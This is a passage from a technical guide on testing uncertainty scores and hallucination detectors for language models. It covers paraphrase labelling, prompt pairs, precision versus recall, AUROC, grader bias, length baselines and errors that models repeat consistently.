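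A stricter rule would be to call an answer known if the model correctly answers at least nine of ten paraphrases of the question, and unknown if it correctly answers none. The questions in between need their own row in the results, because dropping them makes the test easier than real use.

For questions with several right answers, testers can get the labels by asking the model separate yes-or-no questions, since accuracy alone would not show that a model knows only one of the answers, such as "heat". They can label a model as knowing the answers if it accepts every right one and rejects a few plausible wrong ones. Tomov and colleagues' datasets could supply the questions, but not these labels.

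### Pairs that change one thing

Pairs of prompts can show what a score responds to. In a style pair, both prompts ask when *Mrs Dalloway* came out, but one asks for only the year and the other for a friendly sentence. In an obscurity pair, the wording stays the same, but a little-known novel replaces *Mrs Dalloway*. A sound score should stay about the same across the style pair and rise for the little-known novel. The table gives invented average changes, in nats.

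| Score | Change in style | Change in obscurity |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over strings | +0.90 | +0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | +0.05 | +0.70 |

Entropy over strings changes more when the prompt requests a sentence than when the model lacks the fact. Semantic entropy passes this test, but it may not change at all between a request for a novel by Woolf and a request for one by an obscure writer.

An obscurity pair is useful only if the model's knowledge differs between the two prompts, so testers should confirm that accuracy falls on the more obscure one. For style pairs, they should decide in advance how large a change they will treat as negligible, because a difference that is not statistically significant may only mean that there were too few pairs.

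Averages can also hide large changes. If asking for a sentence raises the score by 0.5 on half the questions and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, the average change is zero. Lin and colleagues found such cancellation in agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task in steps. At each step, their agent estimated its chance of success on a question-answering task. The estimates were on average 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The overall calibration error of 0.125 did not show this reversal, so their protocol reports the signed gap at each stage. The same practice suits prompt pairs, as does reporting the average absolute change.

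### How good recall can hide false alarms

Suppose a detector flags answers for a person to check. The table gives invented results for 100 questions with one right answer and 100 with several. Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong.

| | One right answer | Several right answers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 30 | 10 | 40 |
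| Errors flagged | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Right answers flagged | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 77% | 11% | 31% |
| Share of right answers flagged | 10% | 70% | 44% |

Recall alone would not show that the detector works less well on questions with several right answers. Recall is 80% throughout, but precision falls from 77% on the first set to 31% on the combined one. On questions with several right answers, precision is 11%, compared with 10% for flagging at random.

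Precision depends partly on how common errors are, and the second set has fewer of them. The last row avoids this problem because it covers only right answers. The detector flags one in ten right answers on questions with a single right answer and seven in ten on questions with several, as you would expect if it treats every difference in meaning as a lack of knowledge.

### What each measure rewards

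AUROC measures how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones. For a detector that either flags an answer or doesn't, it equals the average of the recall and the share of right answers left unflagged. That average is 0.85 for the questions with one right answer, 0.55 for those with several, and 0.68 for the combined set. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it doesn't show whether one cut-off suits both kinds of question. A score could rank answers perfectly within each group and still need a cut-off of 0.3 for one and 1.2 for the other.

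Concordance extends the same idea to errors that come in degrees, such as the KL divergence from a reference distribution. Suppose three questions have KL divergences of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, and scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. The scores order two of the three pairs correctly, so the concordance is 0.67. Every pair counts equally, so misordering divergences of 0.01 and 0.02 lowers the concordance as much as misordering 0.01 and 3. Concordance also inherits any fault in the reference, such as penalizing a model that always gives the same right answer.

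Accuracy after abstention measures what a user gains if the system withholds its most uncertain answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* reports it when the system answers 90% and 80% of questions. The measure rewards removing errors but does not directly penalise withholding right answers. If the detector in the example withheld everything it flagged, accuracy on the combined set would rise from 80% to 92%. But the system would answer only 29 of the 100 questions with several right answers, and accuracy on this type of question would rise only from 90% to 93%.

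The possible gain also depends on the model's initial accuracy. If a model is right half the time and the system answers 80% of questions, even a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one can't raise accuracy above 62.5%. Withholding answers at random would leave accuracy at about 50%. Comparing a result with both figures is fairer than comparing accuracies between models.

Reading a score as a probability also requires checking its calibration, but a well-calibrated score can be useless for finding errors. Lin and colleagues show this with a Llama 3.1 8B agent on simulated household tasks. Adjusting the agent's stated chances of success reduced the calibration error from 0.65 to less than 0.001, but the adjusted forecasts were nearly constant and their AUROC was 0.498, about chance level. The protocol therefore includes a calibration measure, a ranking measure and the Brier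 score (the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1).

### Where test results mislead

Answer length can make an uncertainty score look better than it is. Scores based on the probability of a whole string rate long answers as uncertain, and some automatic graders tend to mark long answers wrong because they count how many words match a short reference. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders. Using an answer's length as its uncertainty score was competitive under the graders that compared words or embeddings, but came last when another language model did the grading.

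Their analysis also shows why random grading errors do less harm. Suppose a share *a* of the answers marked right are right, a share *b* of those marked wrong are wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Their formula then simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the methods' order stays the same on average. The order can change if the mistakes depend on something that also affects the score, such as length.

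A test should therefore include a baseline that uses only length. For agents, Lin and colleagues use the number of steps taken so far. On the household tasks, this baseline predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76 for a Qwen3.5 9B agent, compared with 0.53 for the agent's own stated chance of success. They advise against using the final number of steps, because nobody knows it during a run and failing runs tend to be long.

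Language models are usually better graders than word counts, but they have biases too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the standard for grading others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Giving the grader a trusted reference answer reduces this risk. For questions with several right answers, the reference must list all of them. Otherwise the grader will mark the missing ones wrong, and a detector that flags variation will get credit for finding errors that don't exist. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any model grader against human judgements before using it on a new task.

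Entailment errors affect the scores. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) sorted wrong answers by whether a model repeated them. Replacing a test based on shared words with two-way entailment changed the category of between 15% and 47% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. Anyone checking the clustering by hand should cover all four groups of questions, since a classifier that handles dates well may do badly with book titles.

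Balanced test sets make precision look better than it will be in use. A detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of right answers has a precision of 89% if half the answers are wrong, but 30% if only 5% are wrong. AUROC is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reveal this drop. Balancing is useful for training and for comparing methods, as in Ahdritz and colleagues' tests within narrow bands of entropy, but precision should be measured on a test set with realistic shares of wrong answers and of questions with several right answers.

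Labels and scores are noisy when each question is sampled only a few times. Darshan and colleagues found that labels based on three samples agreed with labels based on 18 for only about 79% of wrongly answered questions. Testing on few questions also makes the results uncertain. In the worked example, the detector caught eight of ten errors on the questions with several right answers, and a 95% confidence interval for that recall runs from about 44% to 97%.

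Testers can estimate such intervals by repeatedly redrawing the test set at random and recomputing the results. They should redraw whole questions, keeping each question's samples and paraphrases together. Lin and colleagues likewise redraw whole agent runs, because the steps of a run share an outcome. They also refit any trained part of a score on every redraw, which roughly doubled the width of the intervals for two of their scores.

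### Errors that the model repeats every time

A false answer that a model repeats in every sample varies no more than a fact it knows, so no method based only on variation can tell them apart. If 12 of 30 errors are of this kind, a variation-based detector can catch at most 18 of the 30, a recall of 60%, unless it also flags every answer that never varies.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples all had the same meaning. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the errors that remained.

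They then tested detectors on each type of error separately, using four models. Semantic entropy distinguished inconsistent errors from right answers with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with AUROCs of only 0.36 to 0.54. Self-consistent errors are defined as ones that don't vary, which explains part of this gap. But detectors that don't compare samples, including probes on the model's hidden states, also did worse on self-consistent errors.

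The measured rate of repeated errors depends heavily on the definition. Darshan and colleagues sampled three answers per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted an error as repeated if at least two answers matched. Depending on the model and dataset, 16% to 77% of the wrongly answered questions had a repeated error when answers were matched by shared words, and 7% to 56% when they were matched by two-way entailment. Two matches out of three is a much looser standard than 16 out of 16, so many of these errors would show some variation in a larger sample.

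The same question can produce a repeated error in one model and varied errors in another. When asked to name Dickens's final, unfinished novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), one model answered *Bleak House* three times, while another gave three different wrong answers. Testers therefore need a separate list of the questions that cause repeated errors for each model.

Some of these errors occur even though the model has learned the fact. Simhi and colleagues found that models made 9% to 43% of their errors on facts they had learned with high certainty in the wrong answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues studied a different group, errors that no rewording corrects. They call these "confabulations", although Farquhar and colleagues use that word for wrong answers that change from run to run. A model can give a different wrong answer to every rewording, so these figures do not measure repeated errors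 directly.

One of their findings still suggests a simple first step, which is to invite the model to answer "I don't know". When one of the instructions did this, the share of wrong answers in this group fell from 36% to 4%, because the model expressed doubt in at least one version of the question. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50% of the remaining errors, with large differences between detectors.

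Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before answering, can supply a fact that the model lacks or contradict one it has wrong. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) recommends retrieval for highly consistent errors, along with editing the facts stored in the model. In tests by Kim, Gal and colleagues, only methods that used outside knowledge corrected a clearly meaningful share of the errors that survive rewording, and those methods fixed only about 20% of the ones they detected. The researchers suggest that the result depends on whether the added text contains the missing fact. A system that searches only when its samples disagree will never look up an error that it repeats in every sample, so it needs another reason to search, such as a rule to check every dosage or legal citation.

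A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues ran each answer through another model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined the result with a probe on the original model. With probes trained and tested on the same dataset, this raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Among the second models they tried, larger ones worked best, and the combined score then relied mostly or entirely on the second model's probe. Much of the gain in those cases probably came from the second model's greater knowledge.

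Studies seem to disagree about how often models share mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong options more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports average agreement of 87% on the wrong option among the models that failed a question. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

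These figures have different denominators. The 9.6% includes questions that the second model answered correctly, while the 60% and 87% cover only questions that both or several models got wrong. Multiple-choice questions also leave fewer ways to be wrong. When choosing a second model, the most useful figure is how often it would repeat the first model's mistakes on the questions you plan to ask. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a related measure. It pairs every sample from one model with every sample from the other and, among pairs with at least one wrong answer, calculates the share in which both samples give the same wrong answer. For four example pairs of models on difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2% to 47%.

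Some repeated errors will still go undetected, including falsehoods that all the models learned. Testers can estimate how common these errors are by checking a random set of unanimous answers, those on which every sample agrees, against a reliable outside source. If 14 of 200 such answers are wrong, the estimated error rate for unanimous answers is 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 11%.
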